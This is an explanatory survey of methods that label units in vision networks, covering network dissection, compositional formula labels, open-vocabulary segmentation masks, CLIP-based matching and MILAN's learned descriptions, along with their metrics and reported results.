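# Open-vocabulary descriptions of units in vision networks: CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and their successors

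## Units, concept labels and the limits of a fixed vocabulary

Automatic neuron description is a branch of interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside. Its methods attach a word or short phrase, such as "dog" or "red fruit", to a single component of a network that processes images, to give a rough inventory of what the network responds to. The work began in 2017 with network dissection, which took every label from a fixed list of concepts that people had marked in photographs. Later methods dropped the fixed list, and they differ in where the words come from and what counts as evidence that a word fits.

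### Units, activation maps and probing sets

Most of these networks are convolutional. An image enters as a grid of pixels and passes through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small patterns of weights learned in training. A filter slides across the grid from the layer below and computes one number at every position. These numbers form one channel of the layer, and that channel is a unit. Many papers use "neuron" for the same thing, as *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) points out. In a layer without a spatial grid, a unit is a single neuron that produces one number per image.

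A convolutional unit's activation map is the grid of numbers it produces for one image. High values show where in the image the unit responds. For example, the map may be near zero everywhere except over a dog's head. To learn what a unit responds to in general, a researcher runs a large collection of images, called the probing set, through the network and records the maps. The probing set need not be the training set, but its contents matter, because a unit that responds only to violins will show nothing useful on photographs without violins.

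A single layer can contain hundreds or thousands of units, too many to inspect by eye, and naming them makes them searchable. Names can also help explain measurements of a network's behaviour. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but never "airplane". One unit still responded to airplanes, and a threshold on its peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a separate dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers switched off those four of the layer's 512 units, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. With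 the top 20 switched off, it fell to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

Names also help people audit a network. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used them in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* to find units that respond to human faces in networks trained on images in which every face was blurred.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that a network dissection label doesn't show whether the network actually uses the unit for that concept. Switching the unit off, as in the ski resort experiment, is one way to find out. Without such a test, the label describes only what the unit responds to, and the unit's role in the network's decisions remains a guess.

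### The original network dissection procedure

For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) first assembled a probing set called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". It merges five existing image collections and covers 1,197 concepts, spanning objects, scenes, object parts, materials, textures and eleven colours. For most concepts, people had marked exactly which pixels show the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a dark patch on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

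The procedure treats each unit as if it were a crude tool for outlining one concept, and asks which concept it outlines best. For a unit $k$, the researchers collected the activation maps for all Broden images and found the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the values exceed, counting every position in every image. They enlarged each map to the size of the marked image, filling in the intermediate values smoothly, and kept the pixels that reached the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$: the region where the unit is strongly active. The pixels that people marked with concept $c$ form a second mask, $L_c(x)$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two:

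$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts the pixels in either mask. Both sums run over the whole dataset before the division, excluding images with no labels of the concept's type. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the one with the highest IoU becomes the label.

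For example, a probing set might have 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million pixels in all, with every image labelled for objects. The unit's mask covers the top 0.5%, or 50,000 pixels. If people marked 100,000 pixels as "dog" and 30,000 of the unit's active pixels fall on them, the union is 50,000 + 100,000 − 30,000 = 120,000 pixels, so the IoU is 30,000 / 120,000 = 0.25. That would be a very good score. On the project page for network dissection, Bau and colleagues show units for house, dog, train, plant and airplane with IoUs from 0.087 to 0.293.

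*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* calls the 0.04 cutoff surprisingly low and notes that it comes without explanation. The example partly supports this complaint. If the unit's active pixels fell at random, about 500 of them would land on dogs and the IoU would be roughly 0.003, so the cutoff is about twelve times the chance level. But a unit can pass with only about 5,800 of its 50,000 active pixels on dogs. Almost nine in ten of its strongest responses would then miss dogs, and "dog" would be a poor description of it.

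The range of possible scores also depends on the size of the concept. If sky filled a tenth of all pixels, a unit whose active pixels all lay on sky would still score only 0.05. Bau and colleagues respond to the general worry about the cutoff by saying that a different cutoff changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This is enough for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it does little to show that a particular label is reliable.

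Bau and colleagues also tested an older doubt, that random mixtures of units would look just as meaningful as single units. They used the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places. They rotated the layer's coordinate system to replace its 256 units with random mixtures. A matching correction in the next layer cancels the rotation, so the network's answers need not change, but the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. At least when measured against Broden's list, individual units are better candidates for names than random mixtures.

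### Two limits of the fixed list

The successors of network dissection attack it on cost and on coverage.

People have to mark the pixels where each concept on the list appears in every probing image. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe this work as expensive and prone to inconsistency, and point out that only a few such datasets exist. Adding a concept means going back through the images, and a researcher who wants to probe a network with different images, such as medical scans, has to commission the marking first.

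Coverage is the more serious problem for anyone who reads the labels. If a unit responds to something that Broden lacks, it scores badly however clear its behaviour is. It then gets either no label or the label of a listed concept that overlaps with the pixels where the unit is active. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to splashes of water, which have no clear equivalent in the list. In a middle layer of AlexNet, network dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Crosswalks do contain horizontal lines, but the label alone would mislead a reader about the unit.

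Bau and colleagues compared network dissection's labels with phrases that people had written. They showed crowdworkers 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a label or phrase described most of them. The test covered only units for which people had already agreed on a written description, so each unit had something nameable about it. In the deepest convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the labels and 91% of the written phrases. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The researchers attributed the 37% to the list of concepts, whose colours and textures matched only a minority of first-layer units well. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) concede that the results depend on the underlying vocabulary.

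A longer list of the same kind would be of limited help. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that even in the network with the most interpretable units, only about a quarter of the dataset's concepts match any unit. Annotators therefore spend much of their effort on concepts that match no unit, while some units still have no matching concept.

### How CLIP scores text against images

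CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, made concept labels less dependent on marked pixels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text and trained two networks together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length.

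Training uses batches of $N$ = 32,768 image-text pairs. Each batch has $N^2$ possible combinations of an image and a text, of which only $N$ are real pairs. For every combination, training computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the other $N^2 - N$ combinations. The pairs come from the web, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

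Afterwards CLIP can compare any image with any text. Given an image with vector $I$ and a list of candidate texts with vectors $T_1, \dots, T_M$, it assigns text $j$ the probability

$$p(t_j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(I, T_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp(\cos(I, T_m)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant, set during training, that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The cosine depends only on the image and the one text. The probability depends on the rest of the list too, and it always adds up to 1, so some candidate comes out on top even if none of them fits.

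CLIP picked the right class name 76.2% of the time when choosing among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples, none of which CLIP used. Newer models of the same type do better. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained the models in *SigLIP 2* on a dataset of 10 billion images to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Their best model reaches 85.0% on the same test, against 75.5% for the CLIP model in their comparison.

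Unit labels that depend on CLIP inherit its weaknesses. Radford and colleagues found it poor at counting objects, classifying satellite photographs and spotting tumours in tissue. Single words can also be ambiguous, since "crane" may mean a bird or a machine and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Putting the word into a sentence, "A photo of a {label}.", raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

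### Two senses of "open vocabulary"

CLIP ranks texts it is given, whereas image captioning models generate their own. According to *Attention-based transformer models for image captioning across languages* (2025), a captioning model identifies the important objects in an image and the relationships between them. It then generates a sentence about them by predicting one word at a time.

Researchers use "open vocabulary" both for choosing from a list of candidate labels and for generating free-form text without one. *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024) makes this distinction for ordinary image recognition, contrasting models like CLIP, which need the list, with generative models, which don't.

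In the weaker sense, an open vocabulary is a word list that anyone can edit. CLIP-Dissect normally uses the 20,000 most common English words, but researchers can substitute another list without changing the probing images. The method can only return entries on the list. This restriction makes its answers easy to check, because when the correct name is on the list, researchers can measure accuracy by counting how often the method picks it.

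In the stronger sense of open vocabulary, the method composes the description itself. It can produce "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", an example from Hernandez and colleagues that no sensible word list would contain. Such descriptions are harder to score because a good one rarely repeats the exact wording of the reference answer. They can also be vague or wrong in ways that a fixed list rules out.

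*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) offers a recent estimate of how much an editable list misses in practice. Its system starts from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and a language model proposes further labels over ten rounds, then makes one attempt at a summary. An image generator makes pictures from each proposal, and the proposal's score is the unit's average response to those pictures. The winning label came from the language model for 25% of units on average, while for the rest a class name already on the list beat every proposal. The starting list was short and consisted of object names, so a list of 20,000 words might well have left less to find.

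The methods get their labels from marked pixels, human annotators, CLIP matching, or language models. Network dissection and its direct descendants use marked pixels, although in some later versions a segmentation model marks them by outlining objects automatically. MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues, learns to write descriptions from thousands that human annotators wrote for other units. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations with CLIP's scores for each word on a list. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) explains that Describe-and-Dissect uses ready-made models to describe the images that activate a unit most. MAIA is an agent that can also generate and edit images before describing a unit.

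## Labels tied to marked pixels, drawn by people or by models

Masks take the most work to produce in network dissection, but they let researchers check where in the image a unit responds. Suppose a unit is active on the sky around airplanes. Nearly every image that activates it contains an airplane, so a method that considers only whole images may well return "airplane". Masks expose the error by showing that the unit's active pixels fall on the sky rather than the airplane. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, use a similar example to argue for scoring marked regions instead of entire images.

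The other argument for masks is that anyone with the same network, images and masks can recompute an IoU and get the same number. Bau and colleagues called it an objective score that is comparable across networks. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, contrast it with explanations written by a second neural network, which may be opaque and error-prone and can mention things that aren't in the image. But the scores can be low, and even the best examples on the project page stayed below 0.3.

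### A segmentation model in place of annotators

In their 2020 study of individual units, Bau and colleagues labelled the probing images with a segmentation model instead of relying on marks made by people. The model was trained on ADE20K, a dataset of scene photographs that people had marked. This let the researchers probe with any images and raised the number of concepts to 1,825. Most of these concepts were 1,340 "parts", made by splitting each of 335 object classes into a top, bottom, left and right half. The researchers also loosened the activation threshold from the top 0.5% of values to the top 1%. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the scene classifier from the ski resort experiment, they found units for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

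The segmentation model makes many mistakes, with a mean IoU of only 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. The airplane unit's IoU of 9% therefore measures its agreement with another fallible network. A unit's IoU can fall because the segmentation model missed an airplane, or rise because both networks mistook the same thing for one. The airplane unit also distinguished airplanes in a dataset with ordinary class labels, but most units lack such separate evidence.

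In return, the researchers could study images that nobody could have marked in advance. They examined generators, which are networks that turn random numbers into realistic pictures. When they switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church scenes, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. Forcing 20 door units to be active added doors to buildings, most easily where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or sky. These experiments address the complaint that overlap doesn't show what a unit does, at least for the groups of units tested.

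### Logical formulas

Mu and Andreas kept the human masks and allowed more complex labels. Their method combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT, which act on the masks pixel by pixel. For instance, "(cat AND white) OR dog" covers white cats, and dogs of any colour. The label is the formula whose combined mask has the highest IoU with the unit's active pixels.

There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses beam search. It scores every single concept and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a maximum length. A promising formula can get lost along the way, as a six-pixel example shows. The masks come from La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*:

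| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Concept A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Concept B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| Concept C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

B is the best single concept. "B AND A" covers only pixels 1 and 2, where the unit is active, and scores 2/3. A search that keeps one candidate per step goes from B to "B AND A" and stops there, because adding C doesn't raise the score. But "(C AND NOT A) OR B" covers pixels 1 to 4 and scores 3/4. The search never reaches this formula because it dropped C at the start.

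Keeping more candidates makes such misses rarer but doesn't rule them out. La Rosa and Gilpin built a slower search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts. On Broden, where masks often overlap, they compared it with a beam search that keeps five candidates. The beam search returned a different formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. For the affected ResNet units, the slower search raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077. But formulas with similar scores can differ in meaning. For one unit, the beam search gave "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. The first includes only white sinks, while the second includes all sinks. Scores this close give little reason to rely on a formula's exact logic.

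Mu and Andreas applied their method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a classifier trained on the scene photographs of the Places365 dataset. The mean IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Some increase is guaranteed, because the search can always return a shorter formula. Individual units are better evidence that longer formulas help. Network dissection labeled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other pitches, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The unit responds to sports fields in general, so "bullring" was a poor label. Longer formulas also distinguish units better. Only 42% of single-concept labels were unique, and 15 units were all labeled "pool table". With up to three concepts, 97% were unique.

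Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination. The other 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. Even a meaningful combination can be hard to recognise. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails. Broden has no masks for vertical rails, so the formula lists objects that have them instead, and a person has to work out what the objects share.

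The formulas also predicted some of the classifier's mistakes. One unit responded to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" and contributed strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When the researchers coloured the water in a picture blue, the classifier switched to "grotto", as did several other networks trained on the same photographs. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but only in the network they had examined. These cases show that some of the labels capture something the classifier uses, but the researchers chose them by hand, so they don't show how often a formula would predict an error.

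### Separate labels for five activation ranges

All of these methods use only the top 1% or 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead divide all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with K-means, which groups similar values, and search for a formula of up to three concepts for each range.

Searching five times per unit would have been impractical, since one search took over an hour on their machine. They sped up the search by estimating the highest IoU each candidate formula could reach, using the sizes of the masks and rectangles drawn around and inside them. If this estimate is too low for the formula to enter the beam, the search skips the exact calculation. The estimate never falls below the true value, so the result is the same as that of an ordinary beam search. The average number of exact calculations fell from 39,656 to 129 per unit, and the time fell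 to under two minutes.

In ResNet-18 the mean IoU fell steadily from 0.27 in the lowest activation range to 0.09 in the highest. The labels for the low ranges were mostly of the type "black OR blue OR grey", and the researchers got similar labels in every range when they ran the method on untrained networks. They concluded that the search returns these labels by default when the activations don't match anything in particular. By this standard 93% of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second-lowest were unspecialised, against none of the highest. The check is useful because these defaults can't be identified from IoU alone. A label that covers much of every image will overlap with almost any large region, so the higher IoU in the low ranges doesn't show that units are easier to describe when they are barely active.

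Above the ranges with default labels, labels tend to become more specific as activation rises. One unit responds to streets at several activation levels, in increasingly specific settings. Other units have unrelated labels in different ranges, such as one with "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park". The researchers inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% respond to unrelated things somewhere in their activation range, though they warn that this judgement is subjective.

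### Masks for any list of concepts

Every method up to this point was limited to concepts that someone had marked or that a segmentation model had learned from a fixed list. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, November 2025) lets users specify the concepts themselves. It creates the masks with CAT-Seg, an open-vocabulary segmentation model. Such models build on CLIP or a similar network and can outline things from a text description, including things absent from their segmentation training.

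The user can divide the list of concepts into sub-lists, such as one for bird species and another for body parts. CAT-Seg processes the probing images once per sub-list and assigns each pixel only the best-fitting concept from that sub-list. If "animal" and "cat" were in the same sub-list, each pixel of a cat could get only one of those labels. Putting them in separate sub-lists lets both masks cover the cat, and the search can use whichever mask matches the unit better.

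The search for formulas works as in the 2023 method, with five activation ranges per unit. Users can inspect the results and change the list. For example, one unit's label consisted of synonyms for "brand" and had an IoU of 0.093, but its images seemed to show shops and shop windows. Adding these concepts to the list produced a label with a higher IoU. Unsuitable suggestions do limited harm, because the search adds a concept to a formula only if its mask improves the overlap.

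### Results for scenes and birds

La Rosa and Gilpin first tested the method where human masks were available, to see what the switch to model masks would cost. They labelled all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using ADE20K images and the same concepts for both types of mask:

| Activation range | Mean IoU, human masks | Mean IoU, CAT-Seg masks | Concepts shared by both sets of labels |
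|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The scores are close in every range, with CAT-Seg's masks scoring slightly higher in the upper three. But each column measures overlap with its own masks, and a label can fit CAT-Seg's masks well even where those masks are wrong, so similar scores don't show that the labels are equally accurate. With four other segmentation models, the IoU in the highest range varied from 0.064 to 0.082. Results on other image collections were mostly similar too, with exceptions such as Pascal VOC, a standard segmentation dataset, where CAT-Seg's masks gave 0.051 in the highest range and human masks gave 0.077.

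The method is meant for cases without suitable human masks. La Rosa and Gilpin's example is a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart on a photo collection called CUB. They wrote a list of species, colours, shapes, body parts and patterns, added the ADE20K concepts for backgrounds, and refined it over several rounds. They compared the results with two alternatives. One used human masks, but on ADE20K's scene photographs instead of bird pictures. The other used a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, learned from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. These are the averages over 2,048 units for the highest activation range:

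| Images and masks | IoU | Unit's active pixels that the label covers | Label's pixels where the unit is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, human | 0.052 | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| CUB, fixed vocabulary | 0.029 | 67.4% | 3.3% |
| CUB, CAT-Seg | 0.077 | 18.8% | 13.1% |

The fixed-vocabulary model has a label for "bird" but none for individual species, so it kept producing "bird". That label covers two thirds of the active pixels, yet the units are active on only 3.3% of the pixels it covers, presumably because they respond to particular birds or parts of birds. When people drew the masks, but on the wrong kind of images, some units in the bird network got labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are high for the field, but they measure how the units behave on pictures of pool halls and streets, which is of little use to someone who wants to know how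 the network recognises birds.

La Rosa and Gilpin also recruited 100 people online and excluded three for finishing suspiciously fast. Participants saw images with a unit's active regions visible and rated how many of the concepts in the unit's label met a given criterion, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The criteria were whether the concepts appeared in those regions ("alignment"), had the right level of detail ("precision") and helped with the network's task ("relevance").

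For the scene network, labels from CAT-Seg and from human masks both averaged 3.53 for alignment, and the differences on the other criteria were not statistically significant. For the bird network, CAT-Seg's labels scored 4.30 for relevance, against 2.59 for the fixed vocabulary and 1.51 for the human masks. This gap is partly due to CAT-Seg's list, which La Rosa and Gilpin had filled with terms for telling birds apart. The fixed vocabulary scored higher than CAT-Seg on alignment, 3.83 against 3.32, because "bird" is rarely wrong for a picture of a bird. Participants rated that label as precise even when only a head or wing was visible. They also judged each method on different units, about 20 per method for each network, so some of the differences may come from the units. The study supports the claim that people find CAT-Seg's labels about as good as those from human masks on scenes, but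 it is weaker evidence about which method describes the bird network most accurately.

### Why human and model masks give different labels

The two sets of labels for the scene network agree least in the highest activation range, where labels are most informative. They share 56% of their concepts in that range. Agreement in the lowest ranges means less because many of those labels are defaults, and the two methods often differ only in whether they include "building" (with human masks) or "person" (with CAT-Seg's masks).

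In the highest range, many disagreements are between two names for the same thing. One unit gets the label "cdplayer" from the human masks and "videoplayer" from CAT-Seg's. The annotators and the model probably used different names from the list for the same boxy media player. Neither label misleads a reader much, but an exact comparison counts them as a disagreement.

To find out how common this is, La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones. They merged mismatched concepts under a shared parent term where they could find one, then created new masks. Three rounds of this reduced ADE20K's 150 concepts to 101. They attribute 12% of the concepts to differences in level of detail. A third of these had a usable parent term. The rest were pairs such as "mountain" and "hill" or "traffic light" and "road", which appear together in more than 75% of the images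 that activate the unit. WordNet also has gaps, so they could not use it to merge "cushion" with "pillow".

A further 17% of the concepts appeared together in more than half of the relevant images, and 19% did so rarely or never. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute these cases to the list. In one example, the two methods chose different concepts and different images, but the active regions all showed a similar visual pattern. The list had no word for this pattern, so each method chose the nearest available object. Some disagreements are errors by CAT-Seg, which often labelled upright tanks as arcade machines. These errors are easy to catch by looking at the images.

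The 56% figure therefore overstates the disagreement about what units respond to, but it is unclear by how much. A pair like "traffic light" and "road" could be two names for one scene, or one of the labels could be wrong. Knowing that traffic lights and roads appear in the same photographs doesn't settle which one the unit responds to, which is the question masks were supposed to answer.

### What still limits the method

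Open-vocabulary segmentation models are particularly weak on patterns because they are trained on fixed phrases such as "a photo of a {}", which suit objects better than stripes or spots. La Rosa and Gilpin tried other phrasings and got worse masks. A concept like "vertical rails" or "horizontal lines" may therefore be easy to add to the list but still get a poor mask.

The user must also supply the list of concepts. CAT-Seg assigns every pixel to an entry on the list, so an object missing from the list ends up in another concept's mask and distorts that concept's score. Entries such as "background" and "other" help only if the model learned to use them in training. Adding a word can also shift the masks of unrelated concepts in the same sub-list. Missing concepts are a problem for human masks too. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues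 (2025) tested methods on ImageNet networks and found that those based on Broden did relatively poorly. They attribute this to Broden's lack of animal species and suggest that networks trained on Places365 might suit these methods better.

A very long list takes too much memory, even though it would avoid many omissions, because the segmentation model produces a score for every concept at every pixel. For 10,000 words and an image of 640 by 480 pixels, that is about 3 billion numbers, or 12 gigabytes at four bytes each. Time is also a constraint, since the experiments on the bird network took about eight days per segmentation model on a single workstation.

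All of these methods need an activation map. A neuron that produces one number per image has no active region to compare with a mask. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, notes that formula labels apply mainly to convolutional units. To apply the methods to a vision transformer, which has no convolutional channels, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues copied the neuron's single value to every position in the image. They acknowledge that the methods weren't designed for this, and that it may partly explain the methods' poor scores on that network.

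## Descriptions learned from human annotators: MILAN

A unit in one scene classifier responds to patches of grass near animals, but not to grass on its own. Pixel labels describe this behaviour poorly, because the formula "grass AND animal" covers only pixels that show both at once, and hardly any do. A user of CAT-Seg could add "grass near animals" to the list of concepts, but would have to think of it first. A person who looks at the images that activate the unit most can write the phrase down.

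The example comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, where Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which learns from phrases like this one. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, MILAN was the first method to describe vision units with a generative language model.

The annotators' own descriptions are the best argument for this approach. For one AlexNet unit, three annotators wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". No list of object names would contain the last. People can also be more specific than a list. In MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, Hernandez points out that an image classifier has many units that detect dogs, so "dog" can be accurate for all of them and still be uninformative. A description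 such as "the left side of ears on German shepherds" would be more useful.

### Exemplar sets and the MILANNOTATIONS dataset

MILAN represents each unit by its exemplar set, the image regions that activate it most strongly:

$$E_i = \{x : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ for an image region $x$, and $\eta_i$ is a threshold that only 1% of the unit's activations exceed. As defined, the set includes every possible region above the threshold, so Hernandez and colleagues kept only the 15 images with the highest activations. A mask on each image marks where the unit is active.

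Existing caption datasets were unsuitable for training because each caption describes the scene in a single image, whereas MILAN has to learn what regions from 15 different images have in common. Workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk therefore wrote the training descriptions. They saw one exemplar set at a time and were asked to summarise in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions. To qualify, they had to pick the best description for two test units. They spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned $0.08 for it.

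The resulting dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, covers 20,272 units from seven networks, with three descriptions per unit. (MILAN's project page lists 17,000 units.) Four of the networks are AlexNet and ResNet-152 classifiers, one of each trained on ImageNet and one of each on Places365. Two are BigGAN image generators, one for each image collection. The last is DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet without labels. At $0.08 each, the descriptions cost just under $5,000 in wages, which is cheap for a dataset of this size, but descriptions of images that required expert knowledge would cost much more.

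### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN consists of two models. The first is a captioner, which estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for exemplar set $E$. It adapts Show, Attend and Tell, a captioning model for single images. A ResNet-101 classifier, trained on ImageNet and then left unchanged, converts each of the 15 images into a vector. This vector combines features from five depths of the classifier, from simple textures to whole objects, and includes only features inside the image's mask. A text-generating network then produces the description one word at a time. Before each word, an attention step weights the 15 vectors.

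A captioner used alone tends to produce bland descriptions, because it gives common wording a high probability whether or not the wording fits the picture. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, measured this in an ordinary captioner for everyday photographs. For each picture, they took the five most common captions in the captioner's training data, such as "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and kept those that mentioned something absent from the picture. For 73% of pictures, the captioner gave at least one of these wrong captions a higher probability than a caption a person had written for that picture.

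MILAN corrects for this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares a description's probability for this unit with its probability for units in general:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The second model, a small language model trained only on the text of MILANNOTATIONS, estimates $p(d)$. A description has a high PMI if people would be much more likely to write it for this unit than for units in general.

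Full PMI overcorrects, however. It penalises every common word, including "the", and the descriptions become ungrammatical. MILAN therefore uses a weighted version, taken from Wang and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2. Suppose that the unit from the scene classifier has three candidate descriptions, with these invented numbers:

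| Description | $\log p(d \mid E)$ | $\log p(d)$ | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.2 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | −4 | −3 | −4 | −3.4 | −1 |
| grass around animals | −5 | −12 | −5 | −2.6 | 7 |
| purple lawnmowers | −16 | −25 | −16 | −11 | 9 |

With λ = 0, only the captioner counts, and "grass" scores highest. With λ = 0.2, "grass around animals" scores highest, although it is a less probable caption than "grass". With λ = 1, "purple lawnmowers" scores highest because people almost never write it about any unit.

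MILAN also guards against absurd descriptions by limiting which candidates it re-ranks. It builds descriptions word by word with a beam search, keeps the 50 most probable under the captioner, and re-ranks only these by weighted PMI. This excludes "purple lawnmowers", but also any good description to which the captioner gives too low a probability, so re-ranking can't make up for a captioner that has failed to recognise something.

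### Agreement with people's descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN by comparing its descriptions with those of the annotators, using a measure introduced in *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019). Counting shared words would be a poor way to compare them. In an example from *BERTScore*, the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU, a standard word-overlap measure, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

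BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context. It then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text. The average similarity over the reference's words is the recall $R$, and the average over the candidate's words is the precision $P$. The final score is $F = 2PR/(P + R)$. Raw scores fall within a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also provide a rescaled version, $(F - b)/(1 - b)$, where $b$ is the average score for random pairs of sentences. Unrelated sentences then score about 0 and identical ones score 1. The figures for MILAN are presumably rescaled.

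In one test, the researchers trained MILAN on all the networks except one and then had it describe the units of the one they had left out. They did this for each of the four classifiers:

| Network left out | Annotators with each other | Captioner alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
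| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

PMI improved the score on all four networks, though by only 0.01 on the last. MILAN also scored higher than Network Dissection on each of them.

MILAN's descriptions are closer to the annotators' descriptions than those are to each other. This doesn't show that MILAN describes units better than people do, because a short, typical phrase can be fairly close to several human descriptions that are far from one another. For example, one ResNet unit was described as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The measure may even reward nearly empty phrases, since *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) reports that describing every unit as "depictions" scores higher than any real method on this dataset.

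MILAN's vocabulary is open in principle, but its descriptions are shorter and less varied than people's. In tests of how well it transfers to new units, its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, against 4.5 for the annotators' descriptions, and used about 1,000 different words, against 4,600. MILAN thus used fewer words than Broden has concepts (1,197), although it can combine them into phrases that Broden lacks.

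The researchers also trained MILAN on one kind of network and tested it on another:

| Trained on units from | Tested on units from | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
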